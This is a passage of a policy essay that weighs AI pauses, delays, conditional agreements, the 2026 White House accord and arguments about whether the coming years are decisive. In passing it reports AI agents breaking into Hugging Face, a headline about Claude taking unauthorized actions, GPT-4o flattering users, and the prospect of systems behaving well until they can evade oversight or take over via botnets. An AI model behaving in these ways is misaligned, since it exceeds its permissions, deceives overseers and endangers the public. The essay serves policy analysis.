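0.8 × (0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 25) − 0.2 × 100*h* = 20.2 − 20*h*.

If a trial with 5% of users does 5% of the harm, the result is 19.2, almost as good as in the case where waiting revealed everything. If the trial does all of the harm, the result is only 0.2, and releasing to everyone at once would be better. Laboratory tests that catch a share *d* of harmful systems are worth 20*d*. So, roughly, a limited release is better than a period of testing if the share of the harm it could do is smaller than the share of harmful systems the tests would miss.

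For many ordinary faults, a limited release looks good by this standard. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, noticed only afterwards how badly it flattered people, and withdrew it within days. If a chatbot that gives bad advice reaches a twentieth of the users, it does about a twentieth of the harm. But a system that can copy itself or break into other computers might do as much damage from one account as from a million. And if a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can limit the release to 5% of users.

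Developers can also learn about a system before releasing it widely, as GPT-4's testers did when they found dangerous capabilities before its release. To determine how much people learn from deployment, researchers would need a record of serious faults in many systems that shows how people found each one, whether longer testing would have revealed it, and how much harm it did first. They would also need to know whether lessons from weak systems still apply to stronger ones. Gradual deployment gives useful warnings if milder failures usually come before serious ones, but years of safe use could be misleading if a system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly.

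In either case, the chance to learn from use is mainly a reason to deploy weaker systems before stronger ones. It gives a developer little reason to hurry from one to the next, because learning from each release takes time.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. One is that chips and algorithms may keep improving while developers are not training new models. When the pause ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, and AI capabilities jump. People in the field call the unused potential an "overhang". Bostrom adds that the world would have missed its chance to learn from the weaker systems in between.

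Suppose the capability that developers could reach doubles every six months, even during a pause. After a two-year pause, they could train a system 16 times as capable as their last one. If the pause slowed the doubling to once a year, the new system would be only four times as capable.

Without a pause, though, the world would have reached the same 16-fold level at least as soon, and the pause gives researchers two more years to prepare while the strongest systems are still relatively weak. The objection therefore holds only if a sudden rise is much more dangerous than a steady one. If safety research during the pause reduces the risk by 10% a year, two years reduce it by 19%. The sudden rise would then have to increase the remaining risk by more than 23% for the pause to do more harm than good. That could easily happen if most useful safety work requires access to each new generation of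 models, but it is unlikely if researchers still have plenty to learn from the models they already have.

Some of Bostrom's commenters replied that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. This would prevent the build-up, but governments would need far more control over research and industry to enforce it. A less drastic remedy is to end the pause in steps, with a limit on how much more capable each new system can be than the last. Developers would have to accept the limit even though each had a reason to jump ahead. Pacing creates less of a build-up because developers keep producing intermediate systems. A pause of a few months also creates less of one. At the same doubling time, a six-month pause creates a twofold build-up.

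To answer this question, researchers would need to know how much progress in algorithms depends on experiments with the largest models, whether chip makers keep investing when their biggest customers stop training, and whether larger jumps between models produce more surprises. They could start on the last point now by comparing large and small steps between past models. They can't learn much from the training pauses of 2026, because those lasted only weeks.

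## What happens when one developer waits, and when several agree to

Premise 4 of the case for deploying early is that if a careful actor waits, a worse one takes its place. Whether that happens depends on how long the careful actor waits, how close its rivals are and how they respond. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed work on its next model, and some of its competitors said they might accept a slower pace under certain conditions, so there is now a real case to consider alongside models of AI races.

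### One developer's delay and everyone's delay

A decision to wait affects three things that are easy to confuse: when the developer finishes its next system, when anyone first finishes a system that capable, and how much safety work researchers do before then.

Suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of the next one, and every developer that isn't waiting carries on at its usual speed.

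| Who waits | Delay for those who wait | Delay for the field |
|---|---|---|
| The leader, for six weeks | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| The leader, for a year | 12 months | 3 months |
| The second-placed developer, for a year | 12 months | None |
| Everyone, for a year | 12 months | 12 months |

If the leader is three months ahead and waits six weeks, it is still six weeks ahead when it resumes, so premise 4 is false. If it waits a year, a rival overtakes it after three months, and the remaining nine months of waiting don't delay anyone else. Since leads are only a few months, a leader acting alone can wait for weeks without losing its place, but not for years.

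A company can change how much safety work it does without changing either delay. It can move engineers to safety work without postponing a model, or postpone a model while its staff do what they would have done anyway. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that pretraining researchers also worked on safeguards, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. In six weeks, 150 people do 900 person-weeks of work, which would take a permanent team of 100 people nine weeks.

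Safety research also has to reach whoever deploys first. If the leader waits a year and a rival deploys after three months, the leader's research from the last nine months comes too late for that deployment. Its research from the first three months helps only if the rival learns the results and uses them. So a careful developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a good reason to publish its findings.

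### Amodei's plan of September 2026

Amodei writes that the question about a pause was always how anyone would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

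He also thinks a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He worries that such a swarm could exist within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps, which people could take in a different order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team roughly the access its own employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps assess how it trains its models.
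2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. The evaluators can give a competitor a reason to believe what Anthropic says about its own speed, though they cannot slow that competitor down.

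### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

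Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are so closely matched. That is a fair measure of what Anthropic risks by waiting, but a poor guide to how much the rest of the world gains. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

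The group uses a model of AI progress to estimate how much later certain milestones would arrive if developers adopted a measure. It expects waiting periods to achieve more than the single delay:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
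| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they apply only if the developer keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The figure for the longer wait also depends on the developer applying the rule to every small improvement from January 2027.

The six-week delay achieves so little in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. In a rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, receiving a new model *D* days late sets research back by *D*(1 − 1/*k*) days, where *k* is how many times as fast the new model would make research. With *D* at 42 and a 7% speed-up, the loss is 2.7 days. If the new model would double the pace, the loss is 21 days, and if all research stopped for six weeks, the loss would be the full 42. The same delay therefore achieves more as AI does more of the research. The lost time also adds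 up, because the developer waits again with each new model.

The six-week delay could still serve its stated purpose of making one model safer and harder to steal, because Anthropic's staff can spend that time on the work. But it would give the world very little extra time, since dangerous capabilities would arrive an estimated 2 to 3 days later.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about it asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be such an egregious deception that somebody would report it. An embedded evaluator could find out by comparing the delay with the company's original schedule.

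### Months or many years

Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. Lifland objects that Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could achieve this with little help from international agreements. The AI Futures Project does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. A 60- to 90-day wait would provide only a few months of the many years the group considers necessary, and the rest would probably require an international deal.

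Lifland proposes a pause before the talks, partly to show China that the United States is serious, but the pause could also weaken the American position. If American developers are nine months ahead and the talks last nine months, Chinese developers could catch up before anyone signs, which would give China a reason to negotiate slowly. An announced end date would limit this problem, as would Lifland's fallback plan, which includes other ways of slowing China down.

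Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement over how long to delay is therefore partly about evidence. Amodei's shorter delays will look more reasonable if alignment research goes well in 2027, but the case for delaying many years will be stronger if researchers keep finding new kinds of deception that they cannot remove.

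### Whether slowing down would help China

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win in AI either by publishing the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models. Leavy cites three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months, and thinks developing countries that build on it will give China great leverage.

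His point about open weights is strong if the rules require a developer to be able to withdraw any model, because nobody can withdraw published weights. It is weaker if the rules cover only the most capable systems, because American companies could still publish models somewhat behind the frontier, which is roughly where open-weight models already are.

The second part of the objection is largely arithmetic. If American developers are nine months ahead and work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers continue at full speed, their lead falls to three months. If the Americans stop completely, they end the year three months behind. In either case, China would gain less ground if its companies also slowed down, which might happen if much of their progress comes from copying American methods.

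Anthropic's answer relies on chips. An Anthropic paper on two scenarios for 2028 says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

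The weakness in this answer is that Amodei wants to keep the export controls and also coordinate with China. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow down while the United States is trying to hold it back. The United States might trade the controls in a deal, but only if it were willing to relax them, and then they would no longer protect the lead.

### Companies and employees who want the option to slow down

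OpenAI has said it supports pacing, but mostly as something for governments to organise later. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal rules that would, among other things, write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026). In July it said AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Karpf notes that both Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

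OpenAI has also acted alone. Fortune reports that its new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Altman said in September that the company would delay its stock listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so the delay removed only one source of pressure.

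OpenAI's statement in July was a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,293 two days later (Notebookcheck).

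The employees who signed the open letter do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that developers must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The signatories included many of the most senior researchers.

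Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He argued that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of today's hacking incidents when many signatories mean the end of human control. He also argued that security measures and oversight would not contain a self-improving superintelligence. His criticism is serious if the letter leads governments to prepare only for the milder problem. But no government can yet enforce a slowdown, and one that gained the ability to do so for a mild reason could also use it for a grave one.

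The signatories accept part of premise 4. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But they think a joint slowdown might work, which makes the situation more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

### Promises that depend on other promises

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original promise to pause, which applied regardless of what its competitors did. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. A conditional commitment, a promise to slow down if others do, is easier to keep because the developer never has to wait alone.

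Suppose there are five developers. A would slow down alone, B if at least one other did, C if at least two did, D if at least three did and E if all four did. If A slows down, the others follow one after another. But if B, like C, needs two others, nobody follows A. A contract can solve this if it takes effect only when all five have signed. Each developer then knows that the other four will slow down with it, so everyone's condition is met.

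Any one of the five developers can block the contract. A lower threshold would avoid that, but only if the signatories were willing to let the remaining developer gain on them. Among the largest American developers, xAI is the one whose participation is most obviously in doubt. Mowshowitz found its staff conspicuously absent from the open letter, although Musk later signed the White House accord.

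Conditional promises also require each developer to know what the others are doing. If inspectors would catch a developer cheating within a month, it would gain at most about a month of progress. If catching it would take them a year, it could gain more progress than most current leads between developers.

Some limits are much easier to check than others. Amodei's idea is to block models that reach dangerous capabilities before safeguards have improved enough, but Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, whereas experts may disagree for months about how dangerous a model is. But inspectors would still have to tell research apart from work for customers, which may use the same machines, and better algorithms would let a company make more progress under the same cap. Enforcing a waiting period requires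 access to a company's internal records, because inspectors need to see which models its researchers are using.

### Who pays the evaluators

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose severe fines. He expects an arrangement without such powers to be closer to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, but if they earn a fifth as much for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

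Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection, because he now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators. A government could also pay the evaluators from a levy on all developers, so that no company could replace one it disliked. It would still be hard to stop evaluators from leaving for better-paid industry jobs, though a waiting period before such moves would help.

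Karpf argues more broadly that AI companies should not shape the rules for their own industry. This is a good reason to distrust limits the companies negotiate among themselves, but a weaker reason to reject one company's decision to delay, since outsiders gain the extra time whatever its motives. Some OpenAI employees hold a similar view to Karpf's. Jason Wolfe, who signed the letter, wrote that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, and that the public first needs far more information about what companies are training and using internally.

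### Antitrust and a legal speed limit

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If five AI companies agreed to postpone their next models, a court might view them as a cartel restricting supply. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, listed antitrust among the difficulties of a slowdown. A company can safely announce its own delay, as Anthropic did, but it has much less freedom to negotiate what its rivals will do in return. Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements, or set the limits itself, in which case the companies would not need an agreement.

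Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' practices. The other two elements are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing more generally. He also wants the government to be able to block public releases and internal use, and would let states pass stricter laws.

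The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day waiting period from the AI Futures Project's estimates. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

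Much depends on how the rule defines "significantly". If it covered only models at least 10% more capable than the one before, a company could release eight models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and almost double its capabilities without waiting, since 1.09⁸ is about 1.99. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. They would also need a good measure of capability and a definition of capabilities research, because a company could describe a project as safety work even if it also made the next model more capable.

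### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
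- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them a place to discuss the common rules a joint slowdown would need. However, none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could follow the accord fully and still race.

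The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, but he left open the possibility of later laws. His adviser David Sacks already treated it as a success, while Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports. The accord would fail if a company under pressure chose a lenient auditor or ignored a critical one, because the public might never find out and the government could not fine the company for breaking the accord. Publishing the auditors' findings would make it harder for a company to do either.

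### The incident channel with China

A few days earlier, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports. Both governments also said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, analysts told CBS News.

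The channel could be useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, but only if the company noticed it and told the government quickly. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, even though a real attacker would have every reason to give the same one. Chinese officials might also not take the call. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

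The channel does not limit what either country builds, so it cannot stop one from racing ahead while the other waits. It might still make a later agreement easier if the two governments used it to share technical details and each learned that the other reported incidents honestly.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

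A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, differs from the bill in calling for a ban that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely, along with strong public support. The letter had over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Such a condition gives developers a reason to do the research that would end the ban, although people could disagree indefinitely about whether there was a consensus.

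Trump has resisted new safety rules and could veto the bill. Another obstacle is its list of precursor traits. A list that is too broad would cover products that millions of people already use, which is Reason's objection, but if it is too narrow, a company could build a system that falls just outside it and secretly improve that system later.

Even a well-written American ban would not bind developers in other countries. Premise 4 would then apply to the whole country. If foreign developers continued at the same speed, the ban would delay superintelligence by no more than the American lead. Their progress might slow without American research to copy, and the United States could further restrict their access to chips, but neither would guarantee the many years of delay that Lifland thinks are necessary.

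*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test whether an AI could do that, so the draft presumes that any development that exceeds the treaty's limits without permission from a new international body is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors would have to prove only that a project was too large, not what its owners intended.

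That makes cheating easier to punish but no easier to detect. The limits would have to become stricter as algorithms improved, because a data centre that is harmless today might be able to train a dangerous system in a few years. Inspectors would need access to sites that governments consider secret, and what they learned there could leak. The United States would also have to give up its lead. A treaty would fail if either the United States or China refused to join, and probably if either joined expecting the other to cheat.

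## Whether the coming years are decisive

A developer that races accepts dangers it does not understand, and a government that signs a treaty to stop gives up years of benefits. Both choices make more sense if the next few years matter much more than later ones, as premise 1 of the case for deploying early implies.

### What makes a window decisive

Whether a period is decisive depends on how much less the same effort would achieve later. Suppose an infectious disease has ten carriers and the number doubles every week. Doctors with ten isolation beds could end the outbreak now, but after ten weeks there would be 10,240 carriers, and the same beds would hold about 0.1% of them. The first week is decisive even though most of the deaths and nearly all the news coverage come later.

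An eventful period may offer people little influence, or they may not notice when they have a lot. The power to shape the future is also useless to people who can't tell which action would help. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of humanity but had no way of knowing it. By contrast, someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have had influence even if they never used it. MacAskill therefore measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources then, which depends partly on what that person knows.

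The case for haste holds only if the coming years are eventful, early choices have unusually large and lasting effects, and developers can foresee those effects well enough to choose between them.

People can use MacAskill's measure to decide whether to spend money on the far future now or invest it and spend it later. At 5% a year above inflation, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now is better only if today's opportunities are far better than later ones. An AI company can't save its lead in the same way, because rivals catch up if the company does nothing with it. Even a mild decline in influence could therefore be a reason for the company to act.

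### The case for a decisive century

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy, where one disaster would no longer threaten everyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and attributes almost two thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence.

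Karnofsky thinks most of his case for a "most important century" would survive without lock-in. On his blog, Cold Takes, he argues that this century may still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by people to one run by something very different. He also describes three kinds of long-run future: governments might lock in whatever they like, military competition might fill the galaxy with beings that do little except gather resources, or the future might stay open. If this century determines which of these happens, he would call it the most important even if the future stays open. His claim is therefore hard to refute by pointing to later upheavals, but it still depends on what happens this century determining which future follows.

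MacAskill's estimate for Forethought is that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Suppose, for example, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance is 50², or 2,500. Events this century would remove about a third of it if they moved the chance of the good future to either 79% or 21%, because 0.79 × 0.21 × 100² is about 1,660, roughly two-thirds of 2,500. People in 2100 would then know much more about where things were heading, but the outcome would still be uncertain.

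A third is still a very large share for one century. If civilisation lasts another 10,000 centuries, the average century can remove only 0.01% of the original variance. But the one-third figure is MacAskill's personal judgement, and some of the reduction could come from events that nobody can steer. The figure also covers a whole century, whereas a developer choosing a release date cares about the next few years. MacAskill expects AGI to compress many of the important changes into years or decades, and cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045.

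### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project now expects the critical period to begin much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the authors predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

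They got different dates for the superhuman researcher from different methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's evidence | Median of February 2027 |

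The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods all use recent data about AI research and rely heavily on evidence about one company. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report on Anthropic that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. When they also require their model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, it predicts a later date than February 2027. METR's own estimate of the overall speed-up is very uncertain.

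The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and by July they had revised this to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Dates that can move by a year or more within months are a poor basis for an irreversible decision, although these changes were all towards earlier dates.

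Other forecasters were too cautious as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve an open Millennium Prize-type problem until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were a little too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

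Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. He considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass a point of no return that year, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He is right to separate the two events, because an AI researcher that outperforms everyone at Anthropic would make 2027 extremely eventful but would not by itself settle who governs the world or what goals the AI has.

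### The argument from low priors

MacAskill's 2020 paper argues that we are probably not living at the hinge of history. He begins with a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the specific evidence. If civilisation spreads to the stars, a trillion trillion people may still be born. Someone picked at random from among them would have a one in a million trillion chance of being one of the million most influential.

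Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. MacAskill compares this ratio, called a Bayes factor, with the factor of about 3 that a typical successful medical trial provides. The arguments for a hinge of history are informal and mostly about events that have not happened, so he doubts they can provide a factor millions of times larger.

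He adds that the conclusion is "fishy", like finding every card in perfect order after a shuffle. A sensible player would suspect that the pack hadn't been shuffled. People who conclude that they live at the most important moment in history should likewise suspect their reasoning, because they notice what happens around them more easily than what happened long ago or has yet to happen.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that this argument assumes humanity will survive and spread, whereas Parfit called our time critical because it may not. The prior should therefore average over possible population sizes, giving E(1/*N*) instead of 1/E(*N*), where *N* is the number of people being compared, in millions. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior of being among the million most influential is at least 0.1 ×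 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

The same reasoning works even better for whole generations. If there is a 10% chance that ours is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential one left, because no generation would come after it. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will not accept the 10%. The last generation might also be unable to change its fate, in which case being last would give it no useful influence.

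A developer cannot pass its lead to anyone living a million years from now, so it can also ask more narrowly whether the coming decade will be the most influential of the next hundred. The prior probability is 1%. A Bayes factor of 11 would raise it to 10%, and a factor of 99 would raise it to 50%. The latter is demanding, but good evidence of rapid self-improvement could plausibly provide it. MacAskill considers a similar restriction to the next thousand years and replies that the arguments for our time apply about as well to any of the next few centuries.

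He makes this point about economic growth, which he considers the strongest evidence on the other side. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2%, output after 10,000 years would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth has to slow. The most important inventions may well come while growth is still fast, but that period could last centuries.

MacAskill's other argument is historical. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms, thought slavery natural and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it on improving the far future. Since knowledge keeps growing, MacAskill argues, we should expect our successors to be more influential than we are. Mogensen objects that the choice depends on how spending compares with investing at the same moment.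 If both have always been equally good and have improved together, the upward trend gives no reason to save. He also finds it unclear what counts as investing, because almost everything people do for the far future brings its benefits later.

The argument from growing knowledge applies to AI, since researchers in 2036 will probably understand these systems better than researchers do today. But they can use that knowledge only if nobody has already fixed the outcome. MacAskill counts the risk of this happening separately, as a reason to discount the future, so it could outweigh the gain from learning even if he is right about everything else.

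### Whether the danger would pass

A high risk of catastrophe does not make a period decisive by itself. The philosopher David Thorstad shows this with a simple model in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If people eliminate a share *f* of this century's risk, they gain

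*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Eliminating all of this century's risk, *r*, is worth one century of life whether *r* is 1% or 50%, because survivors face the same risk in every later century.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned to destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent it. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, eliminating this century's risk adds an expected 200 centuries of life. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before it falls, eliminating this century's risk adds only about 28.

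Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds for expecting a large and early fall in existential risk. Parfit expected it to come from settling other planets, but MacAskill replies that this would help mainly against dangers confined to one planet. The risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth is only about one in 100 million a year, and a hostile superintelligence could follow people into space.

A different reason to expect the danger to pass is that an aligned superintelligence might prevent most later catastrophes. The years around its arrival would then be a time of perils. But a system able to stop every dangerous project would have something close to the control that makes people fear lock-in. The argument for a short dangerous period therefore depends on trusting the system, or whoever controls it, with that power.

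### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. New methods must first become products, which people and organisations must then adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal despite their huge effects, and they reject the idea of a sudden break or very rapid takeoff. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

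The events of 2026 support part of this view. Todd notes that, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on national output or employment. Thompson, a journalist who admires the essay, points out that jobs and wages for radiologists are still rising, although people once expected AI to replace radiologists. But the sales figures do not suggest slow adoption. Professional-level forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July.

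One of Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific predictions, quoted at their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. In Metaculus tournaments, a team of AI systems trailed a team of professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, cites another benchmark on which AI and skilled forecasters are indistinguishable. The prediction has not failed, because AI has only drawn level, but it now looks much less secure. A reader in 2025 would probably have expected the professionals to keep a clear lead.

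The most important dispute here is about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan earlier told O'Reilly that it would be no exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that his framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it, and thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

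He may be right about jobs, but the coming years could still be decisive. A hospital needs years to reorganise around a new system, but a frontier developer can use a new model for research as soon as it finishes training. Power could therefore shift towards a few companies or governments while most people's work changes slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* gives good reasons not to expect the whole economy to change in 2027, but weaker reasons to rule out a decisive window inside the AI industry, where adoption is already very fast.

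### Evidence from events that lasted for centuries

Economists have looked for the effects of distant events in present-day data. One well-known example is the *mita*, a forced labour system that Spain imposed in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. It required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared districts on either side of the old boundary. She found that the system still lowers household consumption inside the boundary by about 25% and raises the share of children with stunted growth there by about six percentage points.

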